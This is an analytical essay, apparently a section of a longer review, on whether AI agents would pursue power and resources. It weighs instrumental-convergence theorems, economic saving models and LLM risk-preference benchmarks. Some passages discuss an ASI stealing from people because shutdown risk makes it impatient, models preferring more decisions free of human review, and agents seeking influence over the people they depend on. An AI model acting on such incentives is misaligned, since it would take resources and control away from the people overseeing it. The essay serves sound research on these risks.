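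Thorstad objects that the result depends on how the modeller counts states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states where the agent does nothing except count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reassignments of rewards favour going there. We could then make AI agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. We could reply that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, but then we can't infer much from the number of states in the original example either. This seems a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, though not to the theorem itself.

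In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares model an agent that allocates resources among regions of the world, under fixed rules for how resources used in one period produce more in the next. Roughly, they show that the agent will exploit a region it does not care about if doing so yields more resources than it uses up and the agent can use the proceeds elsewhere. The model therefore assumes that resources gained in one region are useful in another. This is a reasonable approximation for money, but much less so for a data centre or influence over a particular person.

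### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, avoids most of these assumptions. His agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of finitely many outcomes. Each plan gives each outcome a probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

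He represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, under three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change the probability, so that no outcome is favoured. The draw must not exclude any range of utilities. And the agent must almost surely value some outcomes more than others. The agent maximises expected utility and is certain that its utilities will not change, unlike Kreps's diner, who values a larger menu because of doubt about future tastes.

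Tarsney first compares two positions, one of which offers every lottery the other does and some more. He proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries, because the additional ones suit some goals and don't hinder the rest. But many agents will be indifferent, since the additional lotteries may be irrelevant to what they want.

His "interiority" result covers positions that enlarge the agent's options in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C. From a weak position, an agent can give each outcome any probability between 30% and 40%, as long as the total is 100%. From a strong position, the range is 20% to 60%. An agent that cares only about getting A can raise its chance from 40% to 60% by taking the strong position, and one that cares only about avoiding C can reduce the probability of C from 30% to 20%. Every agent that is not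 indifferent between all three outcomes does better from the strong position, so an agent with random preferences will choose it with probability 1.

Such an agent will also accept some risk to reach the strong position. Suppose the attempt may fail, and failure always leads to C. The agent that wants only A should try if the chance of failure is below one in three, while the agent that wants only to avoid C should try if it is below one in eight. The theorem guarantees that each agent will accept some risk, but the amount depends on its goal.

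Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute may give an agent power of this kind, by improving its chances whatever it sets out to do. He adds that this involves "quite a bit of idealization", since it assumes that such resources help with every end. Money doesn't help someone whose aim is to live modestly, like the socialist in Schwartz's objection to Rawls. Tarsney also thinks that real options will rarely if ever meet the condition exactly, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. An agent that spends a year making money, for example, can't spend that year on something else.

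### Options that power cannot rank

Sometimes two positions are powerful in different ways. Tarsney constructs such a pair for any number of outcomes. With four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, which leaves each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. The other position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the other three with a probability of 1/6. The table shows the best expected utility for two kinds of agent.

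| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with every outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Satisfied with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please will choose the power to rule something out, much as a comfortable person may care most about insurance against disaster. One that is hard to please will instead choose the power to promote a single outcome. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we don't know which kind it is likely to be. Tarsney uses this example to prove that we can't use any complete ranking of positions by power to predict, for every pair, which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

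A similar problem would arise if an agent had to choose between money and influence. Money might let it attempt more projects, while influence over a regulator might protect it from one particular threat. We could not predict its choice just from knowing that it prefers more power to less.

### What randomly chosen desires favour

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also draws an agent's desires at random, but finds no general tendency to acquire resources, mainly because of how he describes outcomes. He thinks real decisions are "grand world" decisions, in which the description of an outcome includes the choice that led to it. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi may prefer not to interrupt its calculations to collect resources. He proves that when outcomes are described this way, randomly chosen desires are equally likely to favour either act in a one-off choice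 between two.

Tarsney's results apply only if the stronger position offers every outcome the weaker one does. If buying milk with honest earnings and buying it with stolen money count as different outcomes, a thief cannot reach every outcome an honest shopper can. The extent to which the two analyses conflict therefore depends on whether AI agents will care how they achieve their ends. Tarsney accepts that if an agent were averse to seeking power, we could not be certain that it would choose more of it, but argues that if we are truly ignorant, we have no more reason to expect such an aversion than an attraction to power.

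Gallow does find some biases when the agent has at least three options or makes several choices in turn. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single outcome for certain, another leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, and a third leads to any of four. The certain outcome may be very good or very bad by the agent's standards, whereas the other acts average over outcomes it may like and dislike. If the agent's desire for each outcome has a standard deviation of σ, then the expected utility of an act that gives the outcomes probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on has a standard deviation of

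σ√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …).

This comes to σ for the first act, about 0.71σ for the second and 0.5σ for the third. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the agent will choose the three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias is small, and Gallow sees no general reason why acquiring resources should leave less to chance than doing something else.

In many simple decisions, the agent is also more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, because new desires might lead it to choose something it does not want now.

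A third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and there is no penalty for waiting, the first has a 10% chance of being the agent's favourite, so there is a 90% chance that the agent will wait. This is the closest his analysis comes to a preference for general-purpose resources, since someone who keeps her money in the bank can also wait for something she likes better.

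The bias towards having more choices later can conflict with the bias towards leaving less to chance. An agent that saves its money for a market it can't predict will have more choices later than one that spends it today on something it understands, but it also leaves more to chance. Gallow does not show which bias will usually be stronger.

He also warns that a bias towards options that may lead to more choices need not be a bias towards safety. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and will face the same decision again each time it survives. Playing offers the chance of more choices, so, other things being equal, an agent with random desires is much more likely to play than not, at least if it can commit itself to a plan in advance. A strategy for gaining resources could similarly offer many later choices if it worked and none if it failed.

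Gallow's results are good evidence that random desires alone do not make resource-seeking the norm. They are weaker evidence that useful resources would have no special appeal, because none of the multi-stage decisions he works through includes a resource that improves the agent's chances across many goals.

### Making sure of a limited goal

Bostrom has a separate argument that does rest on the agent's own uncertainty. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that it counted correctly and that every paperclip meets the specification, and then to check those checks. Each test would add less certainty than the one before. But if testing had no downside that mattered to the agent, and there was nothing it preferred to do, it would keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

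A simple calculation shows how quickly the benefit falls. Suppose an agent needs 100 units of some resource on a certain date. Before then, a normally distributed shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 units will raise or lower its stock. The agent cares only about whether it has at least 100 units on that date.

| Chance of having enough | Units to hold beforehand | Gain from one more unit |
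|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 4.0 percentage points |
| 90% | 113 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 123 | 0.24 |
| 99.9% | 131 | 0.03 |
| 99.99% | 137 | 0.003 |

Another unit is always worth something to the agent, but after about 130 units, even a small drawback will usually outweigh the benefit. If acquiring each unit is as bad for the agent as a fall of 0.1 percentage points in its chance of success, it should stop at about 127. If the drawback is a hundred times smaller, it should stop at about 141. The agent will go on without limit only if acquiring units has no drawback, so whether it does depends mostly on Bostrom's condition about costs.

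More uncertainty usually makes such an agent want a larger reserve. If the standard deviation of the shock is 20 instead of 10, the agent needs about 147 units for a 99% chance of success. This is not prudence in the strict sense, because the marginal utility of an agent that cares only about reaching a threshold is not convex everywhere. If the agent had only 90 units, one more would raise its chance of success by about 1.8 percentage points under the larger shock, compared with about 2.5 under the smaller one. It is then in much the same position as Bernoulli's prisoner, and a bigger gamble improves its chances.

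The normal distribution also makes extreme shocks very rare. If a loss ten times as large were instead only a hundred times less likely, an agent that needs 113 units for a 90% chance of success would need about 141 for 99% and 228 for 99.9%. So an agent that fears rare disasters, or does not trust its own model of the risks, could have a reason to hold far more than the table shows. Extra resources would not help with every doubt, though. If the agent has misunderstood what its instructions mean by a paperclip, more tests against the same mistaken definition will not reveal the error.

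### From useful to pursued

Thorstad thinks that defenders of the argument often fail to separate three claims:

- Some things would improve the chances of success for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow similarly writes that being a billionaire might be useful to him, but he would rather have the time it would take to become one. Both examples show that the argument's third premise is too simple, because an agent has to weigh the benefit of a resource against what it must give up to get it.

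Some defenders reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so assuming the drawbacks are small already assumes something about its desires. He is right about drawbacks such as breaking a promise, which matters only to an agent that cares about promises. His answer is less convincing for time, effort and the risk of failure, which greater ability would probably reduce for most goals.

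Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions whether extreme resources promote most goals. On the most common view, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, and Sharadin argues that this must always be judged against another action. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but an agent will seldom face that choice. The comparison that matters is between extreme and moderate resources, and he thinks that for many goals extreme resources don't make success any more likely than moderate ones would. In his example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

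The making-sure argument offers a partial reply. The shop may have raised its price, or the buyer may drop the coin on the way, so a second dollar slightly improves his chances. Sharadin's claim that the probabilities are equal is therefore not quite true. But having $1 million rather than $20 improves the buyer's chances so little that almost any downside to getting the extra money would outweigh the gain. Sharadin's conclusion about what an agent with a limited goal will do still holds unless getting further resources has almost no downside.

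Open-ended goals are a harder case for Sharadin. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer. He replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He would be happy to have many millions of dollars, but does not want to spend his life chasing them. An attempt to gain extreme resources can also fail in worse ways than an attempt to gain moderate ones, so even an agent with an open-ended goal may do better to seek only moderate resources.

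A defender can make the argument without claiming that most possible goals are open-ended, because developers choose what to train their systems for, and a company might well ask an agent to increase its profits without naming a limit. This is probably the best reply to Sharadin, but it gives up the claim that almost any goal would lead to the same behaviour. The reply also depends little on uncertainty. An agent that values every further digit of pi equally has linear utility, so it has no precautionary motive for saving. But it may have a stronger reason to keep acquiring resources than a cautious agent with a limited goal, because the benefit it gets from another unit need never shrink.

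Thorstad's third claim is the most demanding, since an agent could seek a great deal of money or compute without taking power from everyone else. Thorstad doubts that we should treat the agent's values as a random draw. He would rather help an old lady cross the road than rob her, and he does not think he could easily have had the opposite values, however many harmful acts we add to the list of things he might have done. Training may likewise make some goals much more probable than others. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it replied that it would not consider giving people tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognise the moral objection, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would act over a long task. To learn that, researchers need to measure models' choices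 as well as their stated answers.

Tarsney does not claim that real AI agents will have random goals either, and he leaves open whether training can reliably remove a tendency to seek power. But he points out that the argument can matter without showing that catastrophe is the most likely result, because even odds that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be reason enough to worry.

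Tarsney also thinks the difficulty of ranking positions by power matters less when an agent has a real chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no other position offers higher expected utility, and a position close to absolute power is nearly as good. An agent might therefore make large sacrifices or take large risks to reach it, unless it could already expect to get most of what it wanted. Having absolute power need not harm anyone else. In his example, each member of a group ordering pizza has absolute power over the toppings if the others would go along with whatever that member suggested. But when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, one can gain absolute power only if the others lose the power to prevent it.

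Few agents could expect to get that far in a world with many strong competitors. Seeking power there would usually be dangerous, and it could mean giving up other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life. Tarsney accepts that in such a world his results may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI agents will do.

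## Whether the economic results carry over to AI agents

The economic results start from the agent's own uncertainty, unlike the argument from convergent instrumental goals, and each has implications for saving, liquidity or control only under further conditions. An AI agent may meet only some of these conditions, which people often meet because most people dislike risk, can run out of money, have years to learn what they want, and can own things.

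### Attitudes to risk

Whether an AI agent is prudent depends on its training. If a company rewards an agent in proportion to profit, for example, the agent has linear utility and so no precautionary motive, though it may still seek money without limit.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, asked nine language models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a fifty-fifty gamble that paid 10 tokens on average. A model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it stops preferring the gamble. The offers rose one token at a time, so a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 counts as risk neutral and a lower one as risk averse.

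In a similar test of OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly treat these questions as arithmetic and pick the option with the higher average.

They also tested gambles in dollars, with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average. In the table, the token columns show certainty equivalents, and the dollar columns show the share of the average payoff that a model would give up to avoid the gamble. Someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility and no other wealth would give up about 13% at any stake.

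| Model | Tokens, choosing for itself | Tokens, choosing for a human | Sacrificed at $10 | Sacrificed at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 9.10 | 7.98 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 9.50 | 9.48 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 9.50 | 9.10 | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9.50 | 9.50 | almost nothing | about 8% |

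Sonnet 5 was risk-neutral when the stakes were 10 tokens but risk-averse when they were $10, so its attitude to risk depends on the unit as well as the amount. Five of the nine models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Some of the caution in these results may therefore reflect the models' predictions of what people would want.

None of these tests measured prudence, because a choice between a gamble and a sure amount reveals only risk aversion.

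The dollar results do contain an indirect hint of prudence. As the stakes rose a millionfold, the share that Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would sacrifice only doubled or tripled. Their aversion to a risk of fixed size therefore fell steeply as the amounts grew, which implies prudence if they maximise expected utility. But this inference treats each payoff as the model's entire wealth and assumes that one utility function covers every stake. It also fails for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was risk-neutral at $10 and risk-averse at $10 million.

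Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk averse. The prompts described each asset only by its expected return and standard deviation, and the models had to answer with a single token, so they could not write out a calculation. This may be why they looked less risk neutral than the newest models in the token test. Mikaelson and colleagues found that early OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when they could reason before answering.

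This method could not have detected prudence either, because the two lotteries in Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger's test have the same average and spread, so they would have looked identical on the menu.

Buchanan and Foster also trained one openly available model further, bringing its risk aversion close to levels they had chosen in advance. Developers could perhaps train prudence in or out the same way. If so, the economics of households is a poor guide to how cautious AI agents will be, because developers can choose how cautious to make them.

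The measured attitudes are not very robust. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly worse third asset could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. An earlier paper, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), reported that GPT-4o and o1-mini matched people's real choices less well in Chinese than in English.

All the economic results also assume that an agent would rather have more than less. One of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios bears on this assumption. It offers a model a choice between a guaranteed number of decisions per hundred that it may make without human review and an even chance of 80 or 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the gamble, which averages 45, to a sure 34. In one reply, Opus 5 preferred a sure 14 to the gamble and wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. A later model,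 Opus 5.5, refused to answer 70% of the questions about AI systems' own resources and standing, so the researchers left it out of their analysis.

These questions were hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that the answers may not predict what a model does as an agent. The answers are reasonable evidence that several recent models calculate averages when presented with a gamble, but much weaker evidence of what the same models would do with a budget over several weeks.

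### Running out of budget

An agent with linear utility can still have a reason for caution if running out of resources would end its task. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent that acts for a fixed number of rounds and tries to maximise its total reward. Each reward *R* is added to its budget *b* or, if negative, subtracted from it. The agent must stop when the budget reaches zero, and it cannot lose more than it has. In each round it chooses the action that maximises

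E[max(*R*, −*b*)] + E[*v*(*b*′)],

where *b*′ is the budget after the round and *v*(*b*′) is what the agent can expect to earn from then on, which is nothing if *b*′ is zero. The first term encourages gambling, because the agent ignores any loss larger than its budget. The second encourages caution, because an agent that has stopped earns nothing more.

In the main example, an assistant's budget is a user's satisfaction, and the user leaves if it falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 90% and otherwise subtracts 20. An extreme answer adds 10 with probability 95% and otherwise subtracts 100.

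| Reply | Average effect, counting all losses | Average effect if the assistant has only 10 to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a satisfaction level of 10, the assistant maximizes its reward by giving the extreme answer, although the moderate one would be better for the user. If 200 rounds remain and satisfaction is 20, even a 5% chance of losing the user could reduce the assistant's expected later reward by about 70 points (5% of 200 rounds at 7 points each). Asking for more detail gives up at most 7.5 points in this round, so the assistant should ask. If satisfaction is high enough that no run of bad luck could drive the user away in the remaining rounds, the assistant gives the moderate answer each time.

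A low budget makes this agent cautious when it has a long future and reckless when it has a short one. The budget at which it becomes neutral also shrinks as the end approaches, so its need for a reserve is finite and temporary. Its motive resembles a firm's motive for holding cash when outside finance is expensive. But the agent never has to choose between spending and saving, so the model describes which actions it takes, not how much it saves.

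Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models on a simple version. A player starts with $1 and each round chooses between a sure $1 and an even chance of winning or losing $10. If the gamble fails, she loses only her $1 but can't keep playing. Over three rounds, always taking the sure dollar earns $3, while gambling once and then playing safe earns $5.50 on average. Over ten rounds, the first plan earns $10 and the second averages $9.

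Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3 gambled at the start of the three-round game and played safe at the start of the ten-round game when the prompt didn't limit their reasoning. When it did, they played safe in the three-round game too. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a statistical result, and newer models have since replaced all three.

The condition probably holds for some AI agents, such as one that trades with a fixed sum and must stop when the money is gone. It holds less well when an operator can refill the budget or start a fresh copy. It also requires the agent to care about rewards it would collect in later rounds.

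Where it does hold, keeping an agent short of resources is not always safe, and a larger fine will not deter an agent that already stands to lose everything it has. Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend rewarding a safe alternative instead.

### Learning before committing

An agent benefits from keeping its resources general only if it will learn something before it has to commit them. Suppose someone gives an agent an hour to convert a thousand files to another format. The agent knows the input, the output and the deadline, so it has little reason to hold back part of its budget. Anything left after the hour is useless to it unless it cares about something beyond the task.

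An agent with a month to find out why a factory's output has fallen cannot know at the start whether it will need more sensor readings, a simulation or an engineer's time, but it will find out as it works. It should therefore keep some of its budget unspent, even if its utility is linear. As developers give agents longer and vaguer tasks, more agents will probably be in this position. But this is mainly a reason to commit a budget late, and a larger budget would help only if the agent could use it.

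Doubt about how long present conditions will last can also increase saving. *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (2026) models households that do not know how persistent their economic circumstances are and revise their beliefs over time. Households that initially think conditions may be less persistent perceive more risk and build larger reserves, which later help them keep their spending steady. The result would not apply to the file-converting agent, which has no later spending to protect. It could apply to an agent that manages its own budget for years, if its preferences are also like the households'.

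### Holding resources without owning them

Unlike most people, AI agents generally can't have a bank account or borrow in their own name. A company can let an agent spend from the company's account, but it can also withdraw that permission. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that AI systems cannot currently buy themselves things like extra GPUs, and don't need money to keep running.

An agent in this position should pay a smaller liquidity premium than a person would, because money gives it fewer choices. Like Marshall's peasants, it also faces return risk, since its operator may take back its savings. If an agent with linear utility thinks there is a 30% chance of losing its whole balance overnight, a dollar kept until tomorrow is worth 70 cents to it on average, so it should spend the dollar today on anything worth more than that.

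The lack of credit has the opposite effect. The joiner needed a larger reserve when nobody would lend to her. An agent will also need one if it can neither borrow nor ask for more and a shortage would end its task. It might prefer to build up something other than money, such as useful data, computing time reserved in advance or a good relationship with someone who has a bank account.

Weak ownership therefore probably gives an agent less reason to hold money, but may give it more reason to seek access or influence. This is only a conjecture from the theory.

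In one test, Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their tokens would determine how many extra GPU cores an AI system received. Opus 5 became more cautious when it was choosing for itself, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol did not change. This suggests some models treat compute as a more serious stake than meaningless tokens. The cautious choice meant accepting fewer cores on average, so the result is not evidence that they want to gather compute.

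### From saving to taking

When the joiner saved as a precaution, she kept more of what she already had and took nothing from anyone else. She acquired more only when she could also work longer hours.

Taking from other people requires two further conditions, neither of which follows from an uncertain future. The agent must be better off taking than earning or trading, even after allowing for resistance and punishment, and it must not object to taking.

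Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, examines the choice between trade and theft. His artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more capable than any person, gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson assumes the ASI is acquisitive and does not derive this from uncertainty.

If people can punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than putting up with it, the ASI will buy the zinc. Thompson then supposes that it is too strong to punish. If people can move to the territory of a rival ASI, or will produce less after losing everything, the ASI has to weigh a large gain now against smaller gains later. Suppose that stealing everything brings it 100 this year and 10 in every later year, while taking a moderate share brings it 40 every year. If it weights each year's gains by δ relative to the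 year before, it prefers the moderate share when

δ(100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

or when δ is at least two thirds. With δ = 0.9, the moderate share is worth 400 in total and stealing everything is worth 190. With δ = 0.5, the figures are 80 and 110.

Thompson expects an ASI to be patient, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But doubt about its survival could make it act impatiently. If its discount factor δ is 0.9 and it thinks there is a 30% chance each year that someone will permanently shut it down, it should weight next year's gains by only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which makes stealing everything the better plan.

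Here, uncertainty about the future encourages the ASI to take more now because it may be shut down later, not as a precaution. For the same reason, it has little use for a reserve. The shutdown risk is also not a pure increase in risk, because it lowers the ASI's expected future gains.

Patience raises the amount of wealth an agent wants to hold, as in the buffer-stock model, but it also gives a powerful agent a reason to leave people enough to go on producing. Thompson warns that making AI systems short-sighted to discourage power-seeking could therefore backfire.

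In his bleakest case, the ASI deals with people only once and nobody can punish it. People respond by producing only what they need to live on, so there is little to steal. The ASI may then pay them in advance to produce zinc. If the trade is worth 50 to it on delivery and ignoring people is worth 20 now, it will pay as long as it values a later gain at least 40% as much as an immediate one.

In the model, wanting more does not determine how an agent will try to get it. But the model is less reassuring than Thompson suggests, because even an ASI that takes a moderate share gives people nothing in return. The result also depends on people's output being worth more to the ASI than the land and energy they use. Thompson argues that people would keep a comparative advantage in simple work while the ASI applied its computing power to harder problems. Comparative advantage means both sides can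 gain from trade, but it does not guarantee that the ASI would gain more that way than by taking the land.

### Other ways for an agent to prepare

An AI agent's substitutes for a general reserve look somewhat different from a person's. If its operator will top up its budget on request, the agent has something like a free overdraft, so it can spend everything on the task and ask for more if something goes wrong. This works only while the operator answers quickly and has resources to spare.

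Information can replace a general resource if it arrives early enough. Suppose an agent must reserve computing capacity for a program that is equally likely to need a lot of memory or a lot of arithmetic. Specialized capacity is worth 100 if it is the right kind and nothing if it is the wrong kind, while general capacity costs the same and is worth 70 either way. Without further information, the agent should choose general capacity. But if a short test run costs 10 and reveals what the program needs, testing first is worth 90. An agent that can learn its needs before buying therefore has less use for a general tool than the joiner, who bought her saw before she knew her orders.

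Developers can also reduce an agent's uncertainty by giving it a narrower job. An agent that only converts files can rely on specialised software.

Control over a partner may be the most worrying substitute. An agent whose work depends on one database or one operator has a relationship to protect that extra money may not replace. Williamson's theory suggests that the agent would first look for a safeguard, such as a promise of notice before its access ends. A joiner can enforce such a promise in court, but an AI agent generally can't, so simple safeguards like this may not protect it. Under the theory, the agent would then have a reason to seek influence over the particular people it depends on. This prediction differs from a general wish for money and compute, and it assumes that the agent cares whether the relationship continues.

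### Experiments on accumulation

Mikaelson and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested how language models choose between options with different risks. None varied how uncertain an AI agent's future income was and recorded how much the agent then accumulated.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) come closer in *AI Financial Advice*, though they studied advice to people. They had about 1,000 American adults write requests for help with spending, saving and investing, gave these to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice throughout their lives. When a request mentioned macroeconomic conditions, usually worries about inflation or a recession, the model recommended a saving rate about 4 percentage points higher and put 2 points less of people's wealth in shares. The comparison adjusted for age, income and wealth.

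Choukhmane and colleagues consider this consistent with a stronger precautionary motive. But someone who mentions a recession may also expect a lower income, which would raise saving even without prudence.

Other parts of the advice fit the theory less well. When a job loss halved the simulated people's income, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about half, even though they had plenty of savings. In a standard model, they would draw on those savings.

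GPT-5.2 also recommended so much saving that a standard model fits its advice only if next year's utility counts 1.034 times as much as this year's. An agent with those preferences and an endless future would have no finite wealth target. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may recommend extra saving because people tend to save less than advisers recommend. When they used a more structured request, the estimated weight fell to 0.99.

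Two 2025 studies put language-model agents into saving problems. Hao and Xie used two-period problems, and Verstyuk and Douglas used a simulated economy. Both belong to a line of research that uses language models to represent human behaviour rather than to find out what an AI agent would do with resources of its own.

A direct test could give copies of an agent the same budget for a long task. Researchers would tell some copies that they will receive another 100 units later, tell the rest that they will receive either 50 or 150 with equal chances, and record how much each copy keeps in reserve. How to interpret extra saving would depend on the scoring rule. With a logarithmic score, like Duffy and Orland's, the experiment would test the agent's skill at working out how much to save. If the score were the total amount spent on the task, extra saving would suggest a habit from training or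 a mistake.

The researchers could then let some copies earn more units through extra work, or take units from another agent at a known cost. Comparing the safe and risky groups would show whether uncertainty makes an agent acquire more or only spend less.
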